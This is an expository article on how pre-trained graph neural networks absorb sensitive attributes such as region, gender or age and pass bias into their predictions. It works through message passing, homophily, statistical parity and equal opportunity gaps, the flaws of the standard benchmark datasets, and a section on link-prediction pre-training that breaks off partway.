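# How Pre-trained Graph Models Absorb Sensitive Attributes and Pass the Bias to Predictions

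## Background: graphs of people, pre-training and measures of unfairness

A pre-trained graph model is a neural network that learns from the structure and contents of a graph without task labels. Developers then adapt it to a particular prediction task. When the nodes are people, the task may be to predict who will default on a loan, who earns above some threshold or what field a person works in. During pre-training, the model can pick up traits such as gender, race, age or region, although no one trained it to predict them, and its later predictions can then differ between groups. Research on this problem combines graph machine learning and algorithmic fairness and uses terms from both.

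### A small social network

An attributed graph is a network whose nodes carry features. For example, the nodes could be six users of a social site and the links their friendships. Ana, Bea and Cora live in the north and are all friends with one another. Dan, Emil and Filip live in the south and are also all friends with one another. Cora and Dan are friends too, which makes seven links. The features come from each user's profile and include age, interests and how often the user posts about football. If predictions about these users should not depend on region, then region is the sensitive attribute, written *s*.

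A graph neural network turns all this into one vector of numbers per person, the node representation, written *h*. The part of the model that produces these vectors is the encoder, and it works by message passing. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, give the general recipe: each layer gathers the vectors of a node's neighbours and combines them with the node's own. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, write out a concrete version:

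$$h_u^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W_a^{(k)}\,h_u^{(k-1)} + W_n^{(k)} \sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is person *u*'s vector after layer *k*, and the starting vector $h_u^{(0)}$ is the list of *u*'s features. $N(u)$ is the set of *u*'s neighbours. Training adjusts the weights in two matrices, $W_a$ for the person's own vector and $W_n$ for the sum over neighbours. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear, and often turns negative numbers into zero.

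As an example with a single feature, football posts per week, Ana has 1, Bea 3, Cora 2 and Dan 6. Each person's own number has a weight of 0.5, and the sum of their neighbours' numbers has a weight of 0.25. After one layer Ana has 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (3 + 2) = 1.75, Bea has 2.25, and Cora, who is also linked to Dan, has 3.5. After a second layer Ana has 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.25 × (2.25 + 3.5), or about 2.31. If Dan starts with 10 instead of 6, Ana ends with about 2.56. She and Dan are not directly linked, but his number reaches hers through Cora. As Dai and colleagues note, a model with *k* layers covers everyone within *k* steps of a person. The most common architecture, the graph convolutional network (GCN), follows the same pattern but scales each message down according to how many links the two people have.

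Friends tend to resemble each other. In a graph, this tendency of linked nodes to share an attribute is called homophily. The h-ratio measures it for a single person as the share of their links that stay within their group. Ana's is 1, since both her friends are northerners, and Cora's is 2/3. Homophily matters because message passing blends each person's vector with those of their neighbours. If the neighbours mostly belong to one group, people in that group drift towards similar vectors, which Agarwal and colleagues give as a reason why predictions may become correlated with the sensitive attribute. Yang, Fu and Li (2025) found in *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* that most users of Pokec, a Slovak social network and the field's most popular data source, link predominantly to people in their own group.

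### Pre-training, then adaptation

The older way to build such a model is to train the encoder and classifier together on people whose labels are known. But labels are expensive, and an encoder trained only to identify defaulters may be of little use for other tasks. The alternative, which Yang and colleagues describe as now common practice, is to first train the encoder by self-supervision, on targets made from the graph itself (for instance, which pairs of users are friends), and then adapt it to a specific task. A model meant to work across many graphs and tasks is called a graph foundation model.

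Practitioners usually adapt a pre-trained encoder in one of four ways. The one that needs the least computation is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on the vectors it produces. Full fine-tuning continues training the encoder's weights, together with the classifier, on the labelled task. An adapter is a small trainable network that transforms a frozen encoder's vectors before they reach the classifier. A graph prompt is a set of trainable changes to a frozen encoder's inputs or messages, so that the same weights produce different vectors.

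These choices affect bias. With a frozen encoder and a new classifier, any group signal in the vectors stays there, and the only question is whether the classifier uses it. A developer can try to reduce bias through an adapter or a prompt. *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the first study of fairness in pre-trained graph models, used an adapter that compresses each vector into fewer dimensions, applies a non-linear function and expands the result to its original size. The adapter has 91% fewer trainable parameters than the encoder.

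Zhang and colleagues pre-train the encoder on the same graph that later supplies the task, rather than on the vast outside corpus that "pre-trained" implies for language models. Bias therefore cannot come from outside data. The encoder and the classifier use the same people and links, but the encoder first trains on the graph's structure and features, and the classifier then trains on the labels.

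### Two gaps and a thought experiment

To say that predictions are unfair, one needs a number. Nearly all the experiments in this field report two, for a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{y}$, a true label $y$ and a sensitive attribute with two values. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, define them in the standard way:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_0 - r_1|, \qquad r_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$$

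$$\Delta_{EO} = |t_0 - t_1|, \qquad t_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\; y=1)$$

The subscript $g$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The first formula gives the statistical parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Some papers abbreviate it as SP and others as DP, for demographic parity. The second formula gives the equal opportunity gap, which is the same difference only among people whose true label is positive.

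Suppose a lender's model judges two groups of 100 people, each with 50 qualified applicants. It accepts 45 qualified and 15 unqualified people in the first group, and 36 qualified and 14 unqualified people in the second. The acceptance rates are 60% and 50%, so the statistical parity gap is 10 points. Among qualified applicants alone, the rates are 90% (45/50) and 72% (36/50), so the equal opportunity gap is 18 points. The equal opportunity gap is larger because nearly all of the disparity is among qualified applicants, while the model accepts unqualified applicants at similar rates in both groups (30% and 28%).

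Closing one gap can leave the other unchanged. If the lender accepted ten more unqualified people from the second group, both groups would have 60 acceptances and the parity gap would disappear. The equal opportunity gap would still be 18 points, and the model would be less accurate.

Even an accurate classifier can have a large parity gap when the groups differ in their labels. In one of the datasets that Qian and colleagues assembled, the task is to tell basketball players from baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute. By their counts, about 92% of one racial group play the sport coded as positive, against 7% of the other, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of more than 85 points. Their GCN had a parity gap of 81 points and an equal opportunity gap of 3.5. Whether such a parity gap is unfair depends on facts about sport that the formula doesn't include.

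A model can score perfectly on both measures by predicting the same class for everyone, so a small gap is meaningful only alongside the accuracy. In one of the same group's runs, on a small network of basketball players, a selection rule picked a version of FairGNN (a model built to hide the sensitive attribute from an adversary) with 47.9% accuracy, an F1 score of zero and gaps of zero, the same result as putting everyone in the negative class.

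Counterfactual fairness starts from a different place. It asks about one person at a time: would the prediction stay the same if the sensitive attribute were different? Agarwal and colleagues state it for the encoder. Flip the attribute of node *u*, keep everything else constant, and the representation should not move:

$$\mathrm{ENC}(u) = \mathrm{ENC}(\tilde{u}^{s})$$

If the vector stays the same, any fixed classifier on top of it will give the same answer, but large gaps between groups can remain. Suppose the lender's model uses postal code and never receives the group attribute as an input. Flipping the attribute then changes nothing, so the model passes, yet the gaps of 10 and 18 points remain. Conversely, a model might fail by reversing its decision on dozens of individuals when their attribute flips, and still accept 50 people from each group, provided the reversals balance.

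Holding "everything else constant" poses another problem, which *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a small loan network whose users have a race, an income and a postal code. If these attributes are correlated in the real population, changing only a user's race can describe a person who hardly exists, and a model's behaviour on such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real people. The paper's method instead searches the data for a real person who is similar in other respects and has the same label.

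### The usual datasets

Much of the evidence about pre-trained models comes from five graphs. The node and link counts below are from Qian and colleagues, except those for Income, which are from Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Task | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | 617,958 friendships | Working field | Region |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | 517,047 friendships | Working field | Region |
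| Credit | 30,000 credit card clients | 1,421,858, from similar payment behaviour | Default on a payment | Age, under or over 25 |
| German | 1,000 bank clients | 21,742, from similar credit accounts | Good or bad credit risk | Gender |
| Income | 14,821 people | 100,483, constructed | Income above $50,000 | Race |

The sensitive attributes in the table's last column deserve more attention than they usually get. Readers who hear that a model is biased will probably think of race or gender, but many of the published results concern which part of Slovakia a user comes from or whether a cardholder is older or younger than 25. These attributes are useful for studying how a signal travels through a model, but we learn less from them about the discrimination that people worry about most.

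The other is the links. In Pokec, a link is a friendship between two people. In German and Credit, a link means that two rows of a table are similar. Agarwal and colleagues made these graphs, along with a third one of defendants released on bail, from tables of individuals. Income comes from the Adult dataset, a census table that also records no ties between people. Zhang and colleagues do not give the rule that produced its links, but similarity between records is the usual one, and *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) calls building a graph from a table this way common practice.

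Links based on similarity can carry the sensitive attribute. According to *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025), the profiles compared in German include age and income, so deleting the age column afterwards would still leave a trace of age in who links to whom. Qian and colleagues also sorted the links by the group and label of the people at each end, and their figures allow a rough estimate of homophily. In Credit, about 96% of links join two people in the same age group, but random links would give about 84%, because 91% of clients are in the larger group. In German, 80% of links join people of the same gender, against 57% at random. In the bail graph, 52% of links join people of the same race, barely above chance.

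Papers that name the same dataset do not always use the same sensitive attribute or the same graph. *FairProp* (2026) takes gender as the sensitive attribute in Pokec instead of region, and *Taipan* (2026) uses region, gender and age, so "bias on Pokec" may refer to a gap by any of the three. The size of Pokec-n also varies between papers. *Taipan* counts 583,616 links, which is the figure in the table plus one link from each user to themselves. Zhang and colleagues count 729,129, which is inconsistent with the average of 16.53 links per user that they print beneath it. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* uses a reduced Pokec-n of 6,185 users, under a tenth of the original. It also builds its own German graph by linking each client to the ten nearest others.

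Some papers even misdescribe the prediction task in Credit. The model predicts whether an applicant will default on an upcoming payment, as *FairMILE* (2022) correctly states. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as predicting whether people's "default payment method" is a credit card, and Wang and colleagues make much the same mistake. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) describes the links in Credit as credit relationships, which they are not. These errors don't change the calculations, but they suggest that some researchers have not looked closely at what the data describe.

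### What is wrong with the datasets

The most thorough criticism comes from Qian and colleagues, who compared a GCN with a plain neural network that receives only each person's features, not the links. They trained every model from scratch on the graph where they tested it, so the comparison does not cover pre-training. They do not say whether the sensitive attribute was among the input features.

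| Dataset | Accuracy without links | Accuracy with GCN | Parity gap without links | Parity gap with GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Credit | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2% | 69.4% | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4% | 70.2% | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| NBA | 67.3% | 72.0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On the three similarity graphs, the links did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and on two of them they reduced it. They also made the predictions much less fair. Qian and colleagues' explanation is that a link based on how similar two rows are adds no information beyond the features, and may well add noise. The sensible response to a GCN's bias on Credit would therefore be to drop the graph, and beating the GCN there is weak evidence for a debiasing method. The GCN is an even weaker baseline than the table suggests, because about 78%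 of the clients in Credit share one label. A rule that gave everyone that label would beat both models on accuracy and have no fairness gap.

Their claim that uninformative links are the main problem with all six datasets seems too harsh for three of them. In both Pokec graphs and in NBA, a network of 403 basketball players connected on Twitter, the GCN gained between 2.7 and 4.7 points of accuracy, so the links do carry information. The problem with Pokec is that its links add only about one or two points to the parity gap, which makes it hard to tell a good debiasing method from a mediocre one. Researchers also merge Pokec's many working fields into two classes to create the labels, which loses most of the detail.

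Measured unfairness can also depend on when training stops. Researchers save many versions of a model during training and have to pick one. Qian and colleagues found that papers use different rules for this, and that one paper used different rules for different methods in the same comparison. They tested three such rules on German with NIFTY, the framework from Agarwal and colleagues. NIFTY pulls a node's representation towards that of a copy with the sensitive attribute flipped, so it needs that attribute as an input. The parity gap was 2.6, 8.2 or 5.6 points depending on the rule. In a second table in the same paper, also for NIFTY on German, the gaps were 1.7, 1.1 and 6.9 points. The rule that gave the largest gap in the first comparison gave the smallest in the second, which suggests that these numbers are unstable. Qian and colleagues propose keeping only the versions within 90 to 95%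 of the best validation scores, then choosing the one with the smallest combined gap.

German is also small. Yang and colleagues test on a fifth of it, so they measure the gap on roughly 62 women and 138 men. If the model accepts about 70% of each group, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of around 7 points from chance alone. Comparing two methods on the same test people and averaging over repeated runs both remove some of that noise, but the two-point improvement that Yang and colleagues report for their method on German is not convincing by itself.

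Qian and colleagues proposed replacements of mixed quality. Some are fully synthetic, with 5,000 nodes and link probabilities that the experimenter sets for each combination of group and label. In one of these, the four combinations are equally common and the features include a noisy code for the sensitive attribute. Using the links raised the parity gap from 1.8 to 11.0 points and accuracy by 8 points. This dataset is close to ideal for testing whether a method can deal with biased links.

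The repaired version of the German dataset is harder to defend. To make the links useful, the repair removed 4,000 between people of the same gender with different credit labels and added 2,500 between people who shared both gender and label. The GCN's accuracy then rose from 71.5% to 82.1%. But the repair used the labels the model is supposed to predict to help decide which links exist, so no bank could build that graph before knowing who was a good risk.

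Occupation, the most natural of the new datasets, links 6,951 Twitter users by who follows whom. Gender is the sensitive attribute, and the task is to predict whether a user works in computer science or psychology. The features are averaged text embeddings of each user's tweets, so gender is not itself an input. A neural network that ignored the links reached 78.6% accuracy with a parity gap of 21.4 points, and the GCN reached 81.7% with a gap of 25.2. Using the links therefore improved accuracy on this dataset but widened the gap, most of which was already present with the tweets alone. A perfect classifier would have a gap of about 34 points, because a much larger share of the men than of the women in the sample work in computer science. Wang and colleagues used Occupation within the year, alongside the older graphs, but adoption elsewhere has been patchy. For example, *FairProp*, from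 October 2026, still tests node classification on Credit, the bail graph and the two Pokec graphs.

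## How features and links reveal group membership

Deleting the sensitive column before training is the simplest precaution against a biased model, but it rarely removes the information, because other columns correlate with the deleted one and links tend to join people of the same group. A self-supervised encoder trains on features and links, so it has access to everything they reveal about a person's group. The experiments below either measured the data directly or trained models on it without pre-training, so they show what a pre-trained encoder could learn about group membership but not how much it retains.

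### Proxy features

A feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute is a proxy for it. In the German dataset, a graph of bank clients, Yang and colleagues found differences between men and women in housing status, in having a guarantor and in length of residence. None of these identifies anyone's gender by itself, but a model can combine them to infer it. Sensitive attributes can also be proxies for each other. *Taipan*, an attack that infers several hidden attributes at once, relies on this. If someone discloses their age, for example, their other attributes and those of their friends may become easier to guess.

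Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, tested the effect of deleting the sensitive columns from synthetic graphs in which each person has two binary sensitive attributes. They measured dependence with the distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two sets of variables are independent. In one dataset, the other features strongly reflected the groups, and deletion only reduced the distance correlation between the features and the two attributes from 0.7276 to 0.7268. In a second dataset, the other features carried little group information, and deletion reduced the correlation from 0.295 to 0.045. Deletion can therefore work when the remaining columns carry little group information, but we can't tell whether they do just by deleting the sensitive ones.

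### Links that follow the group

Links can reveal a node's group even when its features do not. *Taipan*'s claim about friends depends on homophily, which is high in some graphs. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) counts the links within and between groups in four datasets. The last column below shows the share expected if links were random, calculated from group sizes.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Links within a group | Expected from random links |
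|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gender | 52% | 57% |
| Bail | Race | 54% | 50% |
| Credit (sparser version) | Age | 89% | 84% |
| Pokec-z (10,262 users) | Region | 97% | 54% |

*FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 95% of links in both full Pokec graphs join people with the same sensitive attribute, compared with 72% in NBA, where the attribute is nationality. Pokec's links therefore reveal group membership far more than NBA's do. This is unsurprising, since Pokec's links are friendships, its sensitive attribute is region, and friends often live in the same region.

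The figure for German conflicts with the counts from Qian and colleagues, which gave about 80% for what appears to be almost the same graph. The higher figure fits better with their finding that using the links greatly widened German's parity gap, which would be hard to explain if links barely followed gender.

Links in the similarity graphs can retain some information about a deleted column. Agarwal and colleagues linked two people when their similarity reached 80% of the maximum in the German graph, 70% in the Credit graph and 60% in the bail graph.

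Song and Palanisamy also tried to separate the two sources, features and links. They trained a two-layer graph neural network, without activation functions, on four combinations of biased and debiased features and links, training and testing on the same graph. The inputs excluded the sensitive columns, at least in the runs with biased features. Homophily was 80% for the main attribute and 67% for the minor one with biased links, compared with 65% and 57% with debiased links.

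| Features | Links | Parity gap, main attribute | Parity gap, minor attribute | Distance correlation of predictions with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased | Debiased | 10.5 | 6.0 | 0.126 |
| Biased | Debiased | 15.4 | 29.2 | 0.268 |
| Debiased | Biased | 35.9 | 11.9 | 0.170 |
| Biased | Biased | 35.8 | 11.6 | 0.275 |

They conclude that most of the bias comes from the features, and the last column supports this, since biased features add 0.142 to the distance correlation and biased links add only 0.044. But for the main attribute, biased links add 25 points to the parity gap and biased features add 5. Which source matters more depends on the attribute and the measure. In synthetic data, it also depends on how strongly the experimenters biased each source.

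### What one round of averaging does

Message passing combines the two sources, and a small model shows how. Suppose that a feature has a mean of $+\mu$ in one group and $-\mu$ in the other, and that individuals vary around their group's mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. A person in the first group has $d$ neighbours, and a share $r$ of them belong to the same group. Now replace the person's own number with the average of the neighbours' numbers, $\bar{x}$. If the neighbours vary independently, then

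$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}] = r\mu + (1-r)(-\mu) = (2r-1)\mu, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For someone in the second group, the mean is $-(2r-1)\mu$. Averaging has therefore multiplied the gap between the group means by $2r-1$, which is never more than 1, and divided the noise by about $\sqrt{d}$. To guess a person's group from this one number, the best rule is to look at its sign. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the groups are of equal size, the rule is right with probability

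$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) \text{ before averaging}, \qquad \Phi\!\left(|2r-1|\,\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) \text{ after}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r$ above one half, averaging makes the group easier to read when $(2r-1)\sqrt{d}$ exceeds 1.

For example, take a weak proxy with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, and give everyone 16 neighbours.

| Case | Mean in the first group | Noise | Accuracy in guessing the group |
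|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 0.20 | 1.00 | 58% |
| After, $r = 0.9$ | 0.16 | 0.25 | 74% |
| After, $r = 0.5$ | 0.00 | 0.25 | 50% |
| After, $r = 0.1$ | −0.16 | 0.25 | 74%, with the rule reversed |

With $r = 0.9$, averaging shrinks the gap between the groups by a fifth but the noise by three quarters, so the groups overlap much less. With $r = 0.5$, everyone's neighbours are an even mix and the signal vanishes. With $r = 0.1$, as in a dating network where most links join men and women, a high average means that the person probably belongs to the group with low values. The signal is as strong as with $r = 0.9$, and a classifier only has to learn the opposite sign. With 16 neighbours, averaging makes the group harder to infer only if $r$ is between 0.375 and 0.625.

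These numbers are plausible. Users in Pokec-n have about 16 friends on average, and 95% of friendships connect users in the same region. A real profile also has many features. Combining ten independent proxies, each as weak as the one in the example, would identify the group 74% of the time before averaging and 98% after.

Friends resemble each other in more than their group, so their noise is not independent, as these results assume. If any two neighbours' deviations from their group means have a correlation of 0.2, averaging reduces the noise only to 0.5, and the accuracy for $r = 0.9$ is 63% instead of 74%. Most graph neural networks also keep a person's own number alongside the neighbours' average, so the signal in the original feature is not lost when $r = 0.5$.

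When groups differ in size, a high overall share of same-group links can mostly reflect the size of the majority, so the formula has to use each group's share separately. If a share $r_0$ of one group's links stay inside it and a share $r_1$ of the other's, the gap is multiplied by $r_0 + r_1 - 1$. In the sparser version of Credit, 91% of clients are in the larger age group and 89% of links join people in the same group. If both groups have the same number of links per person, about 94% of the larger group's links stay inside it but only 39% of the smaller group's do. The factor is then 0.33, whereas the formula for equal groups would give 0.78.

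Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021) generalised this calculation in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*. They considered random graphs with two equal classes, where pairs link with probability $p$ within a class and $q$ across classes. Averaging multiplies the distance between the class means by $(p-q)/(p+q)$, which equals $2r-1$, and divides the variance by about the number of neighbours. They proved that, if the graph is not too sparse and links clearly favour one's own class, a straight boundary can separate the classes at roughly $1/\sqrt{D}$ of the distance needed without averaging, where $D$ is the expected number of neighbours. Their classes were the task labels, and the result explains why graph neural networks are useful. The mathematics is the same for a sensitive attribute, so the averaging that makes a model accurate can also make it reveal the group.

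Jiang and colleagues derived a condition for sensitive attributes specifically. Let $c$ be the factor by which the gap shrinks, and $m$ the expected number of neighbours per person in the group that has fewer. Bias then increases if $c^2 m$ exceeds 1, which is the square of the condition above. They conclude that only sufficiently strong homophily increases bias, and present this as a correction to the common belief that any homophily does. A larger or denser graph meets the condition more easily because each person has more neighbours to average over. Their theorem shows that an upper limit on the information the features carry about the group increases, not that the information itself does. In the simple model, the accuracy formula shows that the group does become easier to infer from the features.

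Adding layers makes the group easier to read only up to a point. With $r = 0.9$, a second round of averaging shrinks the gap between groups to 0.64 of the original. If all 256 friends of friends were different people, the noise would fall to a sixteenth and the accuracy would reach 98%, but friends of friends overlap, so the noise falls more slowly. Eventually everyone is averaging over the same people and the groups merge. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a competition between a denoising effect within classes and a mixing effect between them. In sufficiently dense random graphs with $N$ nodes, mixing starts to dominate after a number of layers on the order of $\log N/\log\log N$, which grows very slowly. The two- and three-layer encoders in common use may well stop at the depth where the group is easiest to read.

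Links can reveal the group even when $r = 0.5$. In *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, Altenburger and Ugander (2017) studied Facebook friendships at 97 US colleges, where students showed little preference for friends of their own gender. Friends' genders predicted a student's gender poorly, but the genders of friends of friends predicted it considerably better. This is because some people have mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, whatever their own gender, a pattern that Altenburger and Ugander call monophily.

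Suppose that half of the students have 80% female friends and the other half have 80% male friends. A woman's friends are a balanced mix of men and women on average, so one round of averaging removes the gender signal. But 80% of her friends are people who mostly befriend women, so a second round restores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the original gap between women and men, ignoring the paths that lead back to her. A two-layer encoder could therefore pick up gender in a network where a one-layer encoder could not.

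### Leakage before and after propagation

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured how proxies change when a network passes features along links, and introduced FairVGNN, which learns which features to mask. The preliminary experiments used the German and Credit datasets and included the sensitive attribute among the original inputs. Masking only gender in German left the predictions biased. Masking one of several other features instead almost always reduced both fairness gaps.

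Averaging features over neighbours several times can change their correlation with the sensitive attribute. In the German dataset, the correlation changed substantially for two of the first eight features, and one that had been almost unrelated to gender became highly correlated with it. In the Credit dataset, the correlations changed little.

The averaging model explains part of this. A correlation coefficient compares the gap between groups with the total spread, so it can rise while the gap falls. In the worked example with $r = 0.9$, it rises from 0.20 to 0.54. A feature with equal group means would stay uncorrelated in that model, but not necessarily in a real graph, because popular people appear in more neighbourhoods. If the most popular northerners post constantly about football and the most popular southerners never do, a northerner's friends will post about it more than a southerner's,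 even if the two regions post about it equally often overall.

To test whether these changes matter, Wang and colleagues masked the four features most correlated with the sensitive attribute, including the attribute itself. They ranked the features once by their original correlations and once by the correlations after propagation. The table shows the parity gaps for a plain neural network without links, a GCN, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums neighbours' vectors. All three models were trained and tested on the same graph.

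| Dataset | Model | No masking | Masked by original correlation | Masked by propagated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Plain network | 29.3 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| German | GCN | 35.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| German | GIN | 13.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Credit | Plain network | 11.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Credit | GCN | 12.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Credit | GIN | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

Masking made a large difference in German and only slightly lowered the GCN's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks good risks above bad ones. The AUC fell from 74.1 to 73.8 with the first ranking and to 72.8 with the second. In Credit, masking age and its three closest proxies reduced the GCN's gap by less than a point. Either the remaining nine features still carry information about age, or the gap reflects real differences in default rates between the age groups.

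Wang and colleagues attribute the further improvement with the second ranking to leakage during propagation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain network, which doesn't propagate anything, improved too. The improvements are also only 1.5 to 3 points, while the unmasked GCN's gap had a standard deviation of 7 across runs. And because German's links connect similar profiles, the changes in correlation partly reflect how the graph was built. The experiment is good evidence that proxies remain after deletion, but weaker evidence that message passing turns harmless features into harmful ones.

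### Structure beyond homophily

Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a same-group link matters more to a graph's bias if it touches a hub (a person with many links) or closes a triangle of friends, so the share of same-group links may not be enough to describe that bias. After several layers, one person's influence on another depends on the number and strength of the paths between them. Hubs lie on many of these paths, and the same messages travel repeatedly around a small community through triangles.

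The argument is plausible, but a GCN scales down messages to and from people with many links, which partly offsets the effect of hubs. The definition of a hub is also broad. Depending on the setting, it includes anyone with more links than 40%, 50% or 60% of people, so it may well flag most same-group links.

In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested the question on a much larger scale, but for link prediction rather than classifying people. They generated synthetic graphs that resemble networks of political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific collaborations, with 1,024 combinations of group size and homophily for each network. They then trained three standard models on 80% of each graph's links and tested them on the rest. Two of the models, node2vec and a matrix factorisation, learn from the links alone, and the third is a GCN.

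A regression on measurements of a graph's structure could predict how unfair a model would be, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Homophily alone, measured as assortativity, achieved between 81% and 97% of that $R^2$. To look for other effects, Marey and colleagues removed the part of each unfairness score that homophily could explain and checked whether the rest correlated with other structural measures. These included how unequally the groups share the hubs, how mixed people's neighbourhoods are and how unevenly information flows between groups. Greater inequality consistently went with a larger parity gap. The correlations with the equal opportunity gap were positive in some cases and negative in others.

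This shows that homophily probably accounts for most of the bias, but not all of it. It is hard to tell from the correlations how large the additional effects are, and the measure of mixed neighbourhoods is close to a measure of homophily. The parity gap in link prediction also compares the scores of same-group pairs with those of mixed pairs. A model that learns from a homophilous graph will naturally score same-group pairs higher, so homophily may matter more here than it would in predicting someone's occupation. Marey and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend to node classification but did not test this.

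### What counts as amplification

Papers in this field often write that message passing amplifies bias. Yang and colleagues give a layer-by-layer version of the claim in their analysis of ADPrompt, a method that adapts a pre-trained encoder with prompts. They measure disparity at layer $l$ as the length of the sensitive direction, the difference between the two groups' mean representations:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[h^{(l)} \mid s=0] - \mathbb{E}[h^{(l)} \mid s=1] \big\rVert$$

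Each layer then satisfies

$$\Delta^{(l)} \le \gamma^{(l)}\Delta^{(l-1)} + \epsilon^{(l)}, \qquad \gamma^{(l)} = L_\sigma\,\lVert \hat{A}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert$$

The factor $\gamma^{(l)}$ multiplies the most that the activation function, the averaging over neighbours and the layer's weights can each stretch a difference. The term $\epsilon^{(l)}$ covers any remaining disparity from the graph's structure or the non-linearity. Applying the inequality to all $L$ layers in turn gives

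$$\Delta^{(L)} \le \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\gamma^{(l)}\Big)\Delta^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}\gamma^{(k)}\Big)\epsilon^{(l)}$$

The first part is the disparity in the original features, carried through every layer. The second is the disparity that each layer adds, carried through the layers after it. With a starting disparity of 0.4 and two layers that each have $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the final disparity is at most 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15.

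An upper bound that grows with each layer allows the disparity to grow but doesn't show that it does. In the averaging example, with a weight of 1, no activation function and the same number of links for everyone, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound allows a gap of 0.4 after one layer, whether $r$ is 0.9 or 0.5. The actual gap is 0.32 when $r$ is 0.9 and zero when $r$ is 0.5. Showing amplification would require a lower bound or measurements before and after a layer. Yang and colleagues also give no formula for $\epsilon^{(l)}$, so the bound can't be calculated for a real graph, and any network satisfies the inequality if that term is large enough.

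The other difficulty is that rescaling the features changes the gap in means. If the layer in the example multiplies everything by 1.5, the gap for $r = 0.9$ becomes 0.48, larger than the original 0.4. But the noise is also 1.5 times larger, so the group is exactly as easy to guess as without the multiplication.

Whether averaging amplifies bias therefore depends on the measure. With $r = 0.9$ and a weight of 1, averaging reduces the gap in means from 0.40 to 0.32 but raises the accuracy in guessing the group from 58% to 74%. If a classifier accepted everyone with a positive value, the parity gap would triple, from 16 to 48 points.

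Some papers measure bias by the gap in means alone, while others also account for noise. Wang and colleagues prove that averaging multiplies the gap in means by $2r-1$ and infer that lower homophily reduces bias. By that measure, averaging never increases bias on any graph, but Jiang and colleagues account for noise and find that it can. *FairProp* separates the gap in means from the spread within groups and bounds the difference in average predicted probabilities by a sum of the two. Averaging usually reduces both, so for a classifier with fixed weights this bound falls even as the group becomes easier to identify. When the prediction is a number, such as a salary, and the final layer is linear, only the gap in means affects the difference in average predictions.

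For a pre-trained encoder, how easily a classifier can identify the group is usually the more relevant measure, because the new classifier learns its own weights and can amplify a small but consistent difference. But this measure does not determine how unfair the predictions will be. In the NBA dataset, 72% of links join players of the same nationality, yet using the links roughly halved the parity gap in Qian and colleagues' comparison.

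## Why label-free training objectives keep the group signal

Self-supervised pre-training adjusts an encoder's weights to improve its performance on a task built from the graph itself, such as predicting which people are friends. Region and gender are not training targets, but the encoder keeps whatever information helps with the task, and that can include both. How much group membership helps depends on the task and the graph, and on some graphs it hardly helps at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model that captures the semantic information in a graph inevitably captures sensitive attributes too.

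### Predicting links

Link prediction is the simplest objective to analyse. EdgePred samples pairs of people who are not linked and trains the encoder to tell them from pairs who are. A graph autoencoder (GAE) tries to rebuild the whole table of who is linked to whom. Both usually score a pair by the inner product of the two people's vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. With $M$ linked pairs in a set $P$ and $M$ random pairs in a set $Q$, the loss is

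$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2M}\Big[\sum_{(u,v)\in P}\log \mathrm{sig}(h_u^\top h_v) + \sum_{(u,v)\in Q}\log\big(1-\mathrm{sig}(h_u^\top h_v)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{sig}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a score into a probability that the link exists.

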